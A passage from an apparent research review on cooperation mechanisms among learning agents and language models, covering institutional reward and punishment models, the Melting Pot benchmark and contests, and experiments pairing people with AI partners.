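| Occasional checks | 3 | 7 | 0.5 | 6.5 |
| Constant checks | 4 | 8 | 2 | 6 |

Each contribution adds 1 unit to the total, so catching the last free-rider raises net welfare only if it uses less than 1 extra unit. Here it uses 1.5. The scheme with the highest net welfare therefore tolerates one free-rider, who ends up better off than the other three members. Net welfare doesn't measure this inequality because it only adds up the members' outcomes.

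### When a reward is worth paying

Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment*, worked out when an institution should pay people to cooperate. In their simplest model, the Donation Game, a cooperator gives up c so that its partner gains b, with b larger than c, and a defector gives nothing. Any two of the N members are equally likely to meet. The institution spends θ on each cooperator, which raises that cooperator's payoff by aθ. The efficiency a is below 1 if some of the money is lost in the transfer.

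Members change strategy by imitation. Each compares its payoff with another member's and copies the other with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β × (other's payoff − own payoff)))

where β, the intensity of selection, determines how strongly members respond to differences in payoff. When i members cooperate, net welfare is

i × [b − c + (a − 1)θ]

Cooperating stops being a disadvantage when aθ reaches c + b/(N − 1). In a large population, this means spending about c/a on each cooperator, which leaves a net gain of b − c/a. The gain is positive only if a > c/b. With b = 2 and c = 1, more than half of each unit spent has to reach the cooperator. In the common fund, contributing lowers a member's payoff by 0.5 and raises the other three members' combined payoff by 1.5, so a reward breaks even when a third of each unit arrives.

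Institutions usually look for the cheapest reward that secures some target level of cooperation. Whether that reward is also best for welfare depends on the efficiency:

- If a = 1, the two nearly coincide. For 100 members with b = 2, c = 1 and β = 10, the paper's formulas put both the cheapest reward that secures 90% cooperation and the best reward for welfare at about 1.02.
- If a is above 1, the best reward is far higher than the cheapest sufficient one, because each extra unit spent delivers more than a unit. Welfare eventually rises without limit. This has little to do with cooperation, since the money would be well spent even if nobody changed their behaviour.
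- If a is below 1, the best reward is either zero or close to the point where cooperating stops being a disadvantage. It is zero when selection is weak, because members then hardly respond to payoffs. As β increases past a critical value, the best reward jumps from zero to near that point. An institution that insists on a very high level of cooperation may have to spend more than is best for welfare.

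The comparison below a = 1 needs some caution because the printed formula for the smallest sufficient reward divides only one of its two terms by a, although the derivation requires dividing both. At a = 0.8 in the example above, the formula gives 1.02 instead of the correct 1.28. If the graphs use the same formula, they misstate the gap between the two rewards.

A bigger problem is that Nguyen and colleagues add up welfare only while the population is mixed, from when one member with a different strategy appears until everyone behaves alike again. A slower transition therefore scores higher. With 100 members, a = 1 and very strong selection, paying slightly more than the balancing amount cuts the score by 40% because the transition takes fewer rounds, even though the extra payment is a pure transfer and cooperation spreads more reliably. The break-even condition, a > c/b, doesn't depend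 on this way of counting, so it is more trustworthy than the exact optimum.

Simulations support the same conclusion. *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) placed 10,000 agents on a grid, where each played a Prisoner's Dilemma with its four neighbours and copied the highest scorer. One kind of institution rewarded all cooperators whenever their number fell below a threshold, and another rewarded only cooperators with few cooperating neighbours. Under both, the reward that secured cooperation at the lowest cost could differ from the one that gave the highest welfare.

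### Reward or punishment

An institution can instead spend θ on each defector to lower that defector's payoff by aθ. Nobody receives what the defector loses, so each unit spent lowers the group's total payoff by 1 + a. In Nguyen and colleagues' 2026 model, the best amount of punishment was often zero. To find a case where it wasn't, they set b = 5 and c = 0.2, which makes the benefit 25 times the cost. They also proved a condition under which a reward does better than a punishment that shifts the balance between cooperating and defecting by the same amount. If the two are equally efficient and there are 100 members, reward does better whenever a is at least 0.087.

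Leaving out the rounds in which everyone cooperates biases this comparison towards reward, because in those rounds the institution has nobody to punish but still has to reward every member. If rewards have an efficiency of 0.5, delivering 0.5 units to each of four contributors costs the common fund 4 units every round, 2 of which are wasted. With punishment, the only cost in those rounds is monitoring.

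Members can also reward and punish one another. Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions*, simulated plain cooperators, defectors, punishers and rewarders playing a Prisoner's Dilemma (R = 3, T = 5, S = 0, P = 1) on a 100 × 100 grid. Punishers and rewarders both cooperate, but a punisher also pays a cost to lower a defector's payoff, while a rewarder pays the same cost to raise a cooperator's. The researchers varied this cost and the resulting change in payoff between 0 and 3, and added an institution that could raise or lower the payoffs of chosen types by 1.

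Punishers did most to maintain cooperation, while rewarders did more for welfare. The institution's choice of target also mattered:

- Paying plain cooperators left cooperation about where it was without an institution. Defectors exploited the cooperators and took most of the benefit.
- Paying punishers, or punishers and rewarders together, gave the highest cooperation of any reward policy, but plain cooperators died out.
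- Penalising defectors was the only punishment that raised cooperation. Penalising punishers brought it close to zero, because they had been holding defection in check.
- Penalising rewarders did about twice as much damage to welfare as penalising punishers, although it harmed cooperation less.

None of these policies eliminated defectors. With a cost of 0.6 and an effect of 0.4 or 1, cooperation died out whatever the institution did. With an effect of 3, some cooperation survived, but even the best punishment policy kept fewer than a third of the initial cooperators.

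Rewarders have an advantage in group welfare largely because a reward is assumed to give the recipient more than the giver loses. Each punishment takes 0.6 units from the punisher and 3 from the target, so the group loses 3.6 units. Each reward also takes 0.6 units from the giver but adds 3 to the recipient, so the group gains 2.4. That is reasonable for a favour that takes little effort and helps a lot. But when one learning agent hands another part of its own reward, the recipient gains only what the giver loses, so the group gains nothing unless the gift changes behaviour.

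### From copying to learning

The accounting from these models also applies to reinforcement learning, because a destroyed unit is a loss however the members choose their actions, but the size of the incentive needed may differ. Suppose three members of the common fund contribute and one doesn't. A contributor has 1.5 and the free-rider has 2.5, so a member that copies whoever earns more will keep contributing only if the reward is at least 1. A learner compares its own payoffs from the two actions and would gain only 0.5 by keeping its unit, so any reward above 0.5 is enough. In a single group of four, a reward therefore breaks even at an efficiency of 1/2 for imitators and 1/3 for learners. This difference disappears when members form many small groups drawn from a large population.

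Punishment can also backfire because of how learners respond to it. In *Emergence of cooperation under punishment*, Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024) had 10,000 Q-learners on a grid play a mild Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 1, S = −0.1, T = 1.1 and P = 0. In each round, every cooperator had a 20% chance of punishing all its defecting neighbours. Without punishment, about 47% of the agents cooperated. When punishing cost 0.4 per neighbour, fines of 0.60 to 0.62 drove cooperation to almost zero, while fines of 0.63 to 0.65 led to high cooperation. Each cooperator adds exactly 1 to a pair's total payoff in this game, so the slightly weaker fines also eliminated nearly everything the group earned.

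These agents could not cooperate without sometimes having to punish, so they learned to defect to avoid the cost. Agents that could cooperate without punishing might not have learned to defect, though they might have left the punishing to others. At some costs of punishing, the population kept cooperating if the cost had risen from a low level but kept defecting if it had fallen from a high one. A designer who starts with a mild fine and plans to raise it later may therefore lose existing cooperation and find it hard to restore.

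Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, found that more cooperation did not always bring learning agents more reward. Their agents could punish their own partners (direct punishment), agents that had dealt with someone else (third-party punishment), or both. Some populations could also choose partners and see reputations. Third-party punishment led to more cooperation than direct punishment, and using both led to the most. But populations with direct punishment alone earned significantly more reward than the others.

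### Punishing only when it works

One way to limit the cost is to stop punishing agents that don't respond. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, built this into a method called APC. Each agent does the following:

1. Before learning to play, it trains a network to predict which of another agent's actions would hurt its own reward most. An action counts as a defection if the network gives it a higher probability than an even spread over all actions would.
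2. When another agent defects, it punishes with a probability equal to one minus the share of earlier periods in which punishment failed to reduce that agent's defections. If punishment failed in three of ten periods, the probability is 0.7.
3. It sets a strength w between 0 and 1, with 1 for the most harmful action.
4. It pays w times a fixed cost, and the other agent loses w times a fixed fine.

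Nobody receives the fine, so each punishment costs the group w × (cost + fine).

In a public goods game with five agents, each contribution of 1 triples before the group divides it equally. An agent that contributes loses 0.4 but adds 2 to the group's total. If all four others punish a free-rider at full strength, any fine above 0.1 makes contributing the better choice. In tests, a fine of 0.3 was enough for full cooperation at every punishment cost up to 1.4, but the main experiment set both the fine and the cost at 0.7. At those values, the group loses 5.6 when all four others punish a free-rider, and the punishment must bring about at least three later contributions to make up for that loss.

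The researchers also tested APC in four longer games. In the Coin Game, an agent that takes a coin of its partner's colour reduces the partner's reward by 2. In Snowdrift, clearing a pile of snow gives all four agents 6, but the agent that clears it loses 4. In Stag Hunt, catching a stag gives 10 shared points but requires at least two agents, while an agent can catch a hare alone for 1 point. In Foraging, some of the twelve agents can eat forbidden berries, which permanently lowers the value of ordinary berries. The table gives the group's reward from the game, averaged over five runs.

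| Game | Cost to the group of one full punishment | APC | With an untrained predictor | Always punishing defections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin Game | 2.2 | 24.6 | 0.0 | 24.6 |
| Snowdrift | 4.2 | 119.6 | 31.8 | 119.5 |
| Stag Hunt | 0.8 | 19.0 | 0.0 | 19.0 |
| Foraging | 1.4 | 439.3 | 60.6 | 438.8 |

APC did better than seven other methods whose agents could also punish, including LOLA and D3C. D3C, which mixes agents' rewards, came closest to APC in the Coin Game but did worse than ordinary independent learners in Foraging. Two of the other methods gave agents an artificial reward for punishing. With one of them, both agents in the Coin Game ended up punishing every action and never learned to collect coins.

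But these totals leave out both the fines and the costs of punishing, so they are not net welfare. This omission probably explains why always punishing scored almost the same as APC, whose adaptive rule is meant to avoid useless punishment. Agents rarely punish once they have learned to cooperate, so the missing amount may be small by the end of training, though it could be large earlier. Against opponents programmed always to defect, APC agents cut back their punishment, while agents without the adaptive rule kept punishing.

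The amounts gained and lost matter most where a defection does limited harm. If an agent in the Coin Game leaves a coin for its partner, the group earns 1 instead of losing 1, a gain of 2. One full punishment lowers the group's reward by 2.2, so it has to prevent more than one theft to leave the group better off. In Snowdrift, clearing one more pile earns the group 20, far more than the 4.2 lost to a punishment.

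APC also doesn't explain why a selfish agent would punish at all, because a fixed rule determines when agents punish and training changes only how they play the game. An owner could switch off their agent's rule and leave the others to bear the burden of deterrence, which is called second-order free-riding. Because each agent's network detects harm to that agent's own reward, it may flag an action that is good for the group.

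### Costs outside the rewards

Even if fines were counted correctly, the agents' rewards would still leave out the work and computing time these methods require. Reward exchange requires someone to verify what each agent earned. Contracts and mediators take computing time to propose, vote on and enforce, and the payoffs in *CoopEval* don't include that time. Agents that simulate a partner's gains from defecting have to run the game many times for each suspicious action. APC requires a second network for every agent and time to train it.

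Sharing information about rewards is the most common of these costs. If seven agents each send their latest reward to the other six at every step of a 1,000-step episode, they send 42,000 messages. If each message lowers the group's welfare by a hundredth of an apple, the total loss is 420 apples. The best groups in Willis and colleagues' version of Commons Harvest collected about 540. Exchanging reward totals once at the end would take only 42 messages, but that wouldn't work for methods that compare rewards during play. Disclosure can also harm an agent's owner if the rewards reveal the owner's prices or customers, and a fixed amount per message wouldn't account for that harm.

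### A measurement that would settle it

Researchers could answer the question for a given game by training the same agents with and without a mechanism and recording everything it uses up. Net welfare per episode would then be

W = E − L − mM − K/H

where E is the group's reward from the game and L is the reward destroyed by punishment, including what punishers pay. M is the number of checks and messages, and m is the price of each. K is the one-off cost of training with the mechanism beyond the cost of training without it, including any extra reward lost along the way, and H is the number of episodes for which the agents will be in use. If E already includes the cost of punishment, L should be zero.

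Most of these quantities are easy to log, but the price m is harder because it differs between settings such as a warehouse and a hospital. Researchers could instead report the break-even price, at which W equals the group's welfare without the mechanism. If a scheme in the common fund secures full contribution with one check per member each round, the group gains 4 units for four checks. With no other costs, the break-even price is therefore 1 unit per check. Anyone considering the scheme could compare this price with what a check would cost them.

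## Whether cooperation survives unfamiliar partners

Most of the agents described so far played with the partners they had trained with. An agent trained this way learns to handle only the situations its partners create. In Clean Up, for example, an agent might learn to leave the river at a fixed moment because a partner always takes over, but an unfamiliar partner might not.

In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) tested agents in a chemistry game where players carry molecules to keep two cycles of reactions running. One group of agents that had trained together earned an average of 238 each. When the researchers filled every position with copies of a single agent from that group, the average fell to 1.5. Some agents had specialised in one part of the work and relied on others to do the rest.

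All five approaches need tests with strangers, because each makes assumptions about an agent's partners. Strangers may exploit altruistic agents, and guilt worked in Clean Up only when most of the group had it. Fair objectives and models of members' needs use information that strangers may not share. A contract works only if the strangers agree to it. An agent that reciprocates has to judge whether an unfamiliar action is a defection.

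### How Melting Pot works

Leibo and colleagues give the example of a company that makes self-driving cars. It doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic, so they have to drive well in both situations. Melting Pot tests agents in a similar way:

1. Researchers choose a game environment, which consists of a map, its objects and its rules. They can train agents in it for as long as they like and by any method. These agents are the focal population.
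2. The benchmark's designers train a separate background population, which the focal agents never meet during training.
3. A scenario combines the environment with a background population and fixes how many players come from each side. In resident mode, focal agents outnumber background agents. In visitor mode, they are the minority.
4. For each focal position, the test draws an agent at random from the focal population. The researchers can't assign fixed roles in advance, so an agent that can only clean or only harvest is a liability.
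5. The agents play without further training. The score is the average return of the focal agents, and the background agents' returns don't count.

The designers create the background agents by rewarding them for particular events, such as cleaning the river, and then writing short scripts that switch between the learned behaviours. One agent in Clean Up cleans only while others are cleaning.

The first version had 21 environments and about 85 scenarios. Agapiou and colleagues expanded it to more than 50 environments and 250 scenarios, and added games in which players have different roles.

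The common fund shows why the two modes can reward opposite behaviour. Suppose m of its four members are focal agents and all m act alike. If they contribute, each gives up 1 unit and gets back half a unit for each focal contribution, so their average score changes by m/2 − 1. A single visitor therefore scores 0.5 more by keeping its unit, while three residents each score 0.5 more by contributing. Both results hold whatever the background agents do. The highest-scoring agents would find out how many of their own group were present and contribute only if there were enough.

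### Success in training and failure in testing

Leibo and colleagues tested three learning methods, using each to train one group of selfish agents on their own rewards and one group of prosocial agents on the group's average reward. The table gives results for OPRE, a method designed for games with several agents, in eight-player versions of two classic dilemmas. Players collect tokens, each representing one of two strategies, then meet in pairs and receive the corresponding payoffs. In Stag Hunt, stag is the cooperative choice and hare is the safe one.

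| Game and partners | Selfish agents | Prosocial agents |
|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt, training group | 29.5 | 41.6 |
| Stag Hunt, visiting seven stag players | 34.1 | 16.4 |
| Stag Hunt, visiting seven hare players | 26.4 | 2.4 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, training group | 7.1 | 22.8 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, visiting seven cooperators | 28.2 | 5.5 |

The prosocial agents did better in both games during training, but they did far worse with unfamiliar partners. With partners who played hare, they earned little more than the 1.3 earned by an agent that acted at random.

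The researchers explain that the prosocial agents had learned only to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them. This can't be the whole explanation, because the prosocial agents also did badly among stag players and cooperators. They may have relied on familiar partners to start the interactions, an easy habit to learn when everyone shares the reward.

The last row also shows a weakness of the score, which is that it can reward exploitation. Leibo and colleagues write in their notes on that scenario that a rational visitor should exploit the cooperators, so the selfish agents' 28.2 measures how well they did this.

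Later results were less discouraging for prosocial agents. Agapiou and colleagues repeated the comparison with revised agents and more scenarios. Selfish agents still did better across the benchmark as a whole, but prosocial ones did best in the Stag Hunt and Prisoner's Dilemma games, Clean Up and two versions of Commons Harvest. Whether shared rewards prepare agents for unfamiliar partners therefore depends on the game and the details of training.

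Leibo and colleagues also found that the background agents usually earned more when the visitors were prosocial, and that their rewards were usually at least as equally distributed. In Chicken, prosocial visitors greatly increased the background agents' average return but made their returns slightly more unequal, probably because some of them didn't find a cooperator to exploit.

A high score on the benchmark's common scale does not always mean that agents cooperated, because Agapiou and colleagues set the worst agent's return in each scenario to 0 and the best agent's to 1. In Coins, none of the methods they tested learned to cooperate, but the scores looked good because the random agent had lost so much. In one cooking scenario, the random agent did best of all because the background agents were competent cooks and it got in their way less than the trained agents did.

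### A contest with a hand-written winner

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 contest based on Melting Pot that more than 600 people entered. Teams submitted agents for four games, including Clean Up and the eight-player Prisoner's Dilemma. In the third, Allelopathic Harvest, 16 players plant berries of three colours. The berries ripen faster if most are the same colour, but players prefer different colours. In the fourth, Territory: Rooms, nine players claim walls for reward and can permanently remove one another from the game.

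Teams could practise on 22 public scenarios. The organisers then tested the final entries of 23 teams on 51 held-out scenarios, with up to 80 episodes per scenario. On a scale where the worst earlier method scored 0 and the best scored 1, eight teams scored above 1.

The winning team had written a separate set of rules for each game instead of using machine learning. The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* describes these rules. In Clean Up, the agents first lined up along the west wall. At step 35, the two nearest the water became cleaners and the others at the wall became full-time harvesters. A cleaner left for the orchard if it had recently seen two or three other players in the water, so it could leave the cleaning to any strangers who were doing it.

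In Territory: Rooms, the agents began with a fixed sequence of turns and shots, so any neighbour that didn't perform it had to be a stranger. The agents then shared territory with one another and attacked strangers they could reach, while staying out of range of the strangers' beams. They recognised their own group and cooperated within it, as the common-fund calculation suggests.

Trivedi and colleagues defined cooperative intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals in ways that also promote social welfare. But the ranking counted only the focal agents' returns, and high-ranking teams often left the background agents with low returns. The problem was worst with hand-written rules. In one recorded game, two focal agents eliminated the only background agent and then divided the territory.

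The held-out scenarios were also partly familiar to the teams, which received scores on 12 of the 51 during a ten-day practice round and could adjust their agents in response. The organisers suspect that the rest were too similar to the public ones. The top two teams did very well in some games and very badly in others, which an average over all four games hides. The organisers concluded that they should have ranked teams separately for each game and used several measures of welfare.

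### What the high scores measured

Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, reanalysed the contest to find out which abilities lay behind the scores. The organisers had labelled each scenario with the demands it made on agents, such as reciprocity or forgiveness. The reanalysis worked backwards from these labels:

1. The researchers started with 16 demands, each either present or absent in a scenario. They removed duplicates and any demand that didn't go with lower scores, which left seven.
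2. They gave each entry eight unknown quantities between 0 and 1. Seven are abilities, one for each demand. The eighth is a base chance, which represents how well the entry does when a demand is absent.
3. The predicted score for a scenario is the product of seven factors. Each factor is the entry's ability if the scenario makes that demand, and its base chance if it doesn't.
4. A Bayesian method found the values that best fitted 80% of the entry's scores. The researchers used the rest to check the predictions, and discussed only entries for which the model predicted reasonably well.

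Suppose an entry has a base chance of 0.9 and a reciprocity of 0.5. In a scenario with none of the seven demands, its predicted score is 0.9⁷, or 0.48. If the scenario requires reciprocity, the prediction falls to 0.9⁶ × 0.5, or 0.27. Because the factors multiply, strength in one ability can't fully make up for weakness in another.

Higher-scoring entries had clearly higher base chances, meaning they did especially well in scenarios that didn't call for cooperation. They also had some stronger social abilities, but several lower-scoring entries were better than some of them at reciprocity and following conventions. Estimates for teaching, forgiveness and coping with time pressure hardly differed between entries.

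An entry can cooperate well and still rank low because the contest averaged scores over all scenarios. If only a quarter of the scenarios require reciprocity, an entry that scores 0.4 in those and 0.9 in the others averages 0.775. An entry that scores 0.7 in those and 0.6 in the others reciprocates better but ranks lower, with an average of 0.625.

Tešić and colleagues suggest that several leading teams, not only the winner, gained much of their advantage in scenarios where cooperation made little difference. This is plausible, but the profiles are too rough to prove it. Teaching and sanctioning always appeared in the same scenarios, so the estimate for teaching could equally reflect how agents handled sanctions. Partner choice, ostracism and time pressure also always appeared together.

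The model also doesn't account for which game a scenario came from, so an entry that played the Prisoner's Dilemma badly for any reason would seem to lack whatever abilities that game's scenarios required. Trivedi and colleagues found that, of the eight entries they profiled, the contest winner was the weakest in that game.

### Language models among strangers

A contest in 2024 applied the same idea to agents that act through text. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*. Concordia is software for simulating social situations with language models. All 25 final teams had to use the same model, Gemma 2 with nine billion parameters. The teams supplied the surrounding code, which managed the agent's memory, organised its observations and constructed the model's prompts.

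There were five kinds of scenario:

- In Reality Show, contestants talk and then play short rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken or Stag Hunt.
- In Pub Coordination, friends who prefer different pubs try to end up in the same one, although a pub may close unexpectedly.
- In Haggling, merchants negotiate prices.
- In Labor Collective Action, workers can win higher wages if enough of them strike, but each can earn a wage by continuing to work.
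- In State Formation, two villages under threat from raiders negotiate an alliance and have to contribute to it.

A language model served as game master and determined the result of each action, and an automated judge scored the outcomes. The final tests used 14 held-out scenarios, with agents as residents or visitors. The organisers ranked the entries by Elo rating, the system used in chess, and the top six then played one another.

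The entries averaged 0.43 on a scale from the lowest to the highest possible score in each scenario. Only five did significantly better than a simple baseline called the "rational agent". Scores fell by 10 to 20 percentage points when a scenario required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The best entries differed from the baseline mainly in their skill at persuasion. The lowest-scoring entries were poor at discouraging antisocial behaviour, and therefore at enforcing norms.

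The result for persuasion is hard to interpret because Smith and colleagues list persuasion as a requirement for every kind of scenario except Haggling. The lower scores may therefore partly reflect other differences between Haggling and the rest. Several teams also reported much higher scores in practice than in the final tests, which suggests that they had fitted their agents to the practice scenarios. Gemma 2 sometimes produced irrelevant text. The results show only what teams could achieve with this one small model from 2024 and can't be generalised to all language models.

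Much stronger models still have trouble with unfamiliar partners. In *OpenSocialJax*, for example, Claude Opus 5.5 earned far less in the mixed team than with copies of itself. Those agents could not talk, so the test doesn't show whether newer models have become better at persuasion.

Better reasoning doesn't necessarily make models more cooperative. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) and *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita et al., 2025) found that models trained for stronger reasoning cooperated less. In *CoopEval*, however, turning off Gemini 3 Flash's reasoning didn't make it cooperate without a mechanism to encourage cooperation. Reasoning may help a model work out more quickly that free-riding gives it a higher payoff, but a model can also learn this without reasoning.

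### What the benchmarks leave out

Testing agents with many kinds of partner takes a lot of computing time. SocialJax, a suite by Guo and colleagues, reduces that time by running thousands of copies of a game at once on a graphics processor. It contains nine games, most adapted from Melting Pot. A billion steps of training in Coins take about three hours, compared with about 150 hours on the same machine for one of the standard ways of training in Melting Pot.

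SocialJax also has a separate measure of cooperation for each game, such as the amount of river cleaned or the number of apples left on the map. These measures can reveal behaviour that returns don't, but a higher number isn't always better. In the open version of Commons Harvest, agents that aimed for all the reward to go to others left about 38 apples and had a return of 255, while agents with a common reward left only 24 but had a return of 420. The first group left apples for each other, but nobody collected them.

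Guo and colleagues' main results are for agents that trained together. Their Schelling diagrams come closer to a test with strangers because they combine cooperators trained on a common reward with defectors trained on individual rewards. A single defector could ruin open Commons Harvest because the cooperators had learned to harvest only where many apples remained, so they held back even more as the defector stripped the patches. When walls divided the orchard into two rooms, one defector could no longer do severe damage alone, because after emptying one room it still had to find the entrance to the other.

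The table shows what each benchmark or contest measures.

| Test | Main result | Strangers' welfare | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melting Pot | Focal agents' average return | Optional | Optional, among background agents |
| 2023 contest | Focal agents' average return | Examined after the ranking | Not measured |
| Concordia contest | Elo rating and average score | Not measured separately | A language model's rating of each agent |
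| SocialJax | Return and a cooperation measure | No separate strangers | Not measured |

None of them measures members' needs. They include the cost of cooperation only if it affects the rewards, as a fine does, and leave out the resources used for training, messages and monitoring. An entry that negotiates for hours would score the same as one that reaches the same outcome immediately.

Allelopathic Harvest, a game already in Melting Pot, could test whether agents respect different preferences. A player earns 2 for a berry of its favourite colour and 1 for any other. In one scenario, four focal agents that prefer red join twelve background agents that plant green. Agapiou and colleagues expect the focal agents to accept green as the common colour, which is sensible because berries ripen faster when most of them match. But the focal agents' average return doesn't show whether the group could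 have served them better, for example by changing colour halfway through.

### A test that would separate the five approaches

A fair comparison would train one group of agents with each approach, plus a selfish group, in the same games and with the same computing budget. Agents from each group would then play with strangers, with the number of strangers varying from one to all but one of the players. Some strangers would always cooperate, some would always defect and some would reciprocate. Others would come from the groups trained with the other approaches, since a reciprocating agent may treat another group's version of fairness as defection.

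The researchers would report the focal agents' average return. For everyone in the game, including the strangers, they would also report net welfare, the lowest return and the number of members below a minimum set in advance. Net welfare would show whether the focal agents gained only because the strangers lost.

Existing scenarios would also need changes to address three limitations. Background agents in Melting Pot can react to what others do, but their networks are fixed, so an agent that tries to shape their learning has little to influence. They also cannot sign or refuse a contract. In most of the games, all players value the same things, so modeling individual needs cannot improve an agent's performance. The following variations would test each approach hardest.

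| Approach | Variation | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A stake in others' rewards | Strangers always defect | Focal agents keep giving and earn less than selfish agents would |
| A fair group objective | Strangers have trained on a different objective | The worst-off member does no better than with agents trained on the plain sum |
| Modelling needs | Strangers' needs differ from those seen in training | More members fall below their minimum than under equal shares |
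| Changing the rules | Strangers can refuse to sign | One refusal removes most of the gain in net welfare |
| Responding to learning | Strangers keep learning during the test | Strangers learn to defect, or cooperate while earning less than they could by defecting |

Researchers should report results separately for each game, so that a large gain in one doesn't hide a failure in another. They should also keep the strangers' behaviour secret until training ends, and give no scores on the final scenarios before then. Otherwise a team could again win by writing rules for the test.

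## Whether people cooperate with trained agents

In the work discussed so far, trained agents have interacted with other programs. People may respond differently, because they notice who is watching, remember broken promises and may feel freer to exploit a machine than another person. Experiments with human participants have tested agents as partners in a game, as planners that set the terms for a group, and as advisers to individual players.

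### People and agents in the same game

Researchers can have people and agents play the same game separately before mixing them. McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021) did this in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, with 120 people and 120 trained agents playing Clean Up in groups of five. Players could tell each other apart and see how much each had cleaned in one condition, but were nearly indistinguishable in the other.

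The researchers gave the agents a concern for reputation. If c is the amount an agent has cleaned and c̄ is the group's average, the agent's reward was

reward from the game − w₁ × max(c̄ − c, 0) − w₂ × max(c − c̄, 0)

with w₁ between 2.4 and 3.0 and w₂ between 0.16 and 0.20. An agent that has cleaned two units less than average incurs a penalty of about 5.4, while one that has cleaned two units more incurs only about 0.4. Inequity aversion has the same form, but it compares what agents earn and not what they contribute.

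People and agents both cleaned more and earned more when players were identifiable. They also took turns at the river instead of each looking after a separate stretch, and groups that took turns more tended to earn more. The table shows how much of the variation within groups is explained by the change of condition, calculated from the paper's test statistics.

| Outcome | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
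| Amount cleaned | 78% | 39% |
| Group's total return | 87% | 22% |
| Turn-taking | 71% | 9% |

The agents responded in the same direction as the people but much more strongly, especially in turn-taking. The match shows that a concern for reputation could produce this pattern, but not that it does so in people. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025) say in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* that other motives might explain it. They add that anonymity would be very unlikely to affect agents with inequity aversion or a social value orientation, because those agents don't need to know which player did what. Such agents would therefore be poor models of people in this game.

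### Fair, selfish and selfless partners

Many experiments have found that people cooperate less with machines than with other people, a difference called the machine penalty. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent could avoid the penalty by behaving differently.

In one study, 1,152 students in China played ten rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma, with a new partner each time. Before each choice, both players sent two messages. Some students played with each other and the rest with agents that ran on GPT-4, an older language model. Half of the students knew whether their partners were humans or "intelligent machines", and the others knew only that their partners could be either.

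The agents did not learn their behaviour in the game. Written instructions gave each one a persona:

- Selfish agents tried to maximise their own points.
- Cooperative agents tried to help their partner and maximise the joint result.
- Fair agents balanced their own interest against the joint one, with slightly more weight on their own.

No agent had instructions to cooperate or defect, or to keep or break a promise.

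Among students who knew what they were playing with, cooperation with fair agents was 0.11 standard deviations lower than cooperation between humans, a difference that was not statistically significant. It was 0.52 lower with cooperative agents and 0.97 lower with selfish ones. But with 144 students in each condition, the experiment could have missed a drop of up to about a third of a standard deviation with fair agents.

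All three kinds of agent often agreed with students to cooperate, and fair agents did so most often. Cooperative agents always kept their promises, selfish agents frequently broke them, and fair agents occasionally broke them, mainly to avoid a risk or an unequal result. Students cooperated most with agents that broke a few promises. However, the researchers did not vary promise-breaking separately from the rest of the persona, so this result doesn't show that breaking promises makes people more cooperative.

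Wang and colleagues suggest that people cooperate with partners who are willing to cooperate but won't let others exploit them. Students' beliefs fit this explanation. Those who played with fair agents expected the most cooperation from other students, and this expectation was the best predictor of their own cooperation. Those who played with cooperative agents were divided over whether others would return the agents' generosity or exploit it. Partners changed every round, so an agent could not punish a student for an earlier defection, but over ten rounds students could learn what to expect from the agents in general.

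The study measured how often people cooperated but not how much each pair earned. Cooperative agents cooperated far more than fair ones, so their pairs may have earned just as much in total as pairs with fair agents, with more of it going to the student. That division might suit an assistant whose only purpose is to help its partner, but it would be a bad result for an agent that represents an owner.

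### Generosity towards another group

An agent that is generous to outsiders may lose the support of its own group. *Using artificial agents to nudge outgroup altruism and reduce ingroup favoritism* (Igwe and Durrheim, 2024) tested this in two studies with 640 people and 240 agents. The participants believed that all the players were human. Each game had two groups of four, and in every round each player gave one token to any player or kept it. Igwe and Durrheim hoped that the agents would weaken people's usual habit of favouring their own group.

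In the first study, the agents followed a fixed rule of always giving to a random member of the other group. People in the other group responded by giving more across group lines. But the agents' own teammates did not follow their example, and gave them less than they gave human teammates. On a scale adjusted for the number of possible recipients, agents received 0.52 from their teammates and humans received 0.82. Teammates also rated the agents as less fair, at 3.10 out of 5 compared with 3.48 for humans.

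In the second study, each agent adapted by using a statistical model to predict which members of the other group were likely to return a token, then giving its token to one of them. When there were none, about 30% of the time, it gave to a teammate. Favouritism fell over the 15 rounds compared with games without agents, mostly among people who had received tokens from the other group's agents. Teammates no longer gave less to agents than to humans, and participants rated the agents as more human than the actual people.

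The adaptive agents did better, but not necessarily because they adapted. They also gave some tokens to their teammates, while the fixed agents gave none. An agent that gave 30% of its tokens to random teammates might have kept their goodwill just as well. The first study also had no games without agents, so it can't show whether the fixed agents increased favouritism.

Neither study shows a gain in group welfare, because a token was worth the same to the giver and the recipient. The studies also do not show how people would respond if they knew some of the players were machines.

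### When the label makes no difference

Researchers can isolate the effect of the label by keeping an agent's behaviour the same and changing only what people believe about it. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) did this with 236 participants in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, using a game like the common fund. Each group consisted of three people and one program, which the researchers described to some groups as a human and to others as an AI. In each of ten rounds, players had 100 tokens and chose how many to contribute. The fund multiplied contributions by 1.5 and split the total equally among the four players, so a contributor got back 0.375 tokens for each token contributed.

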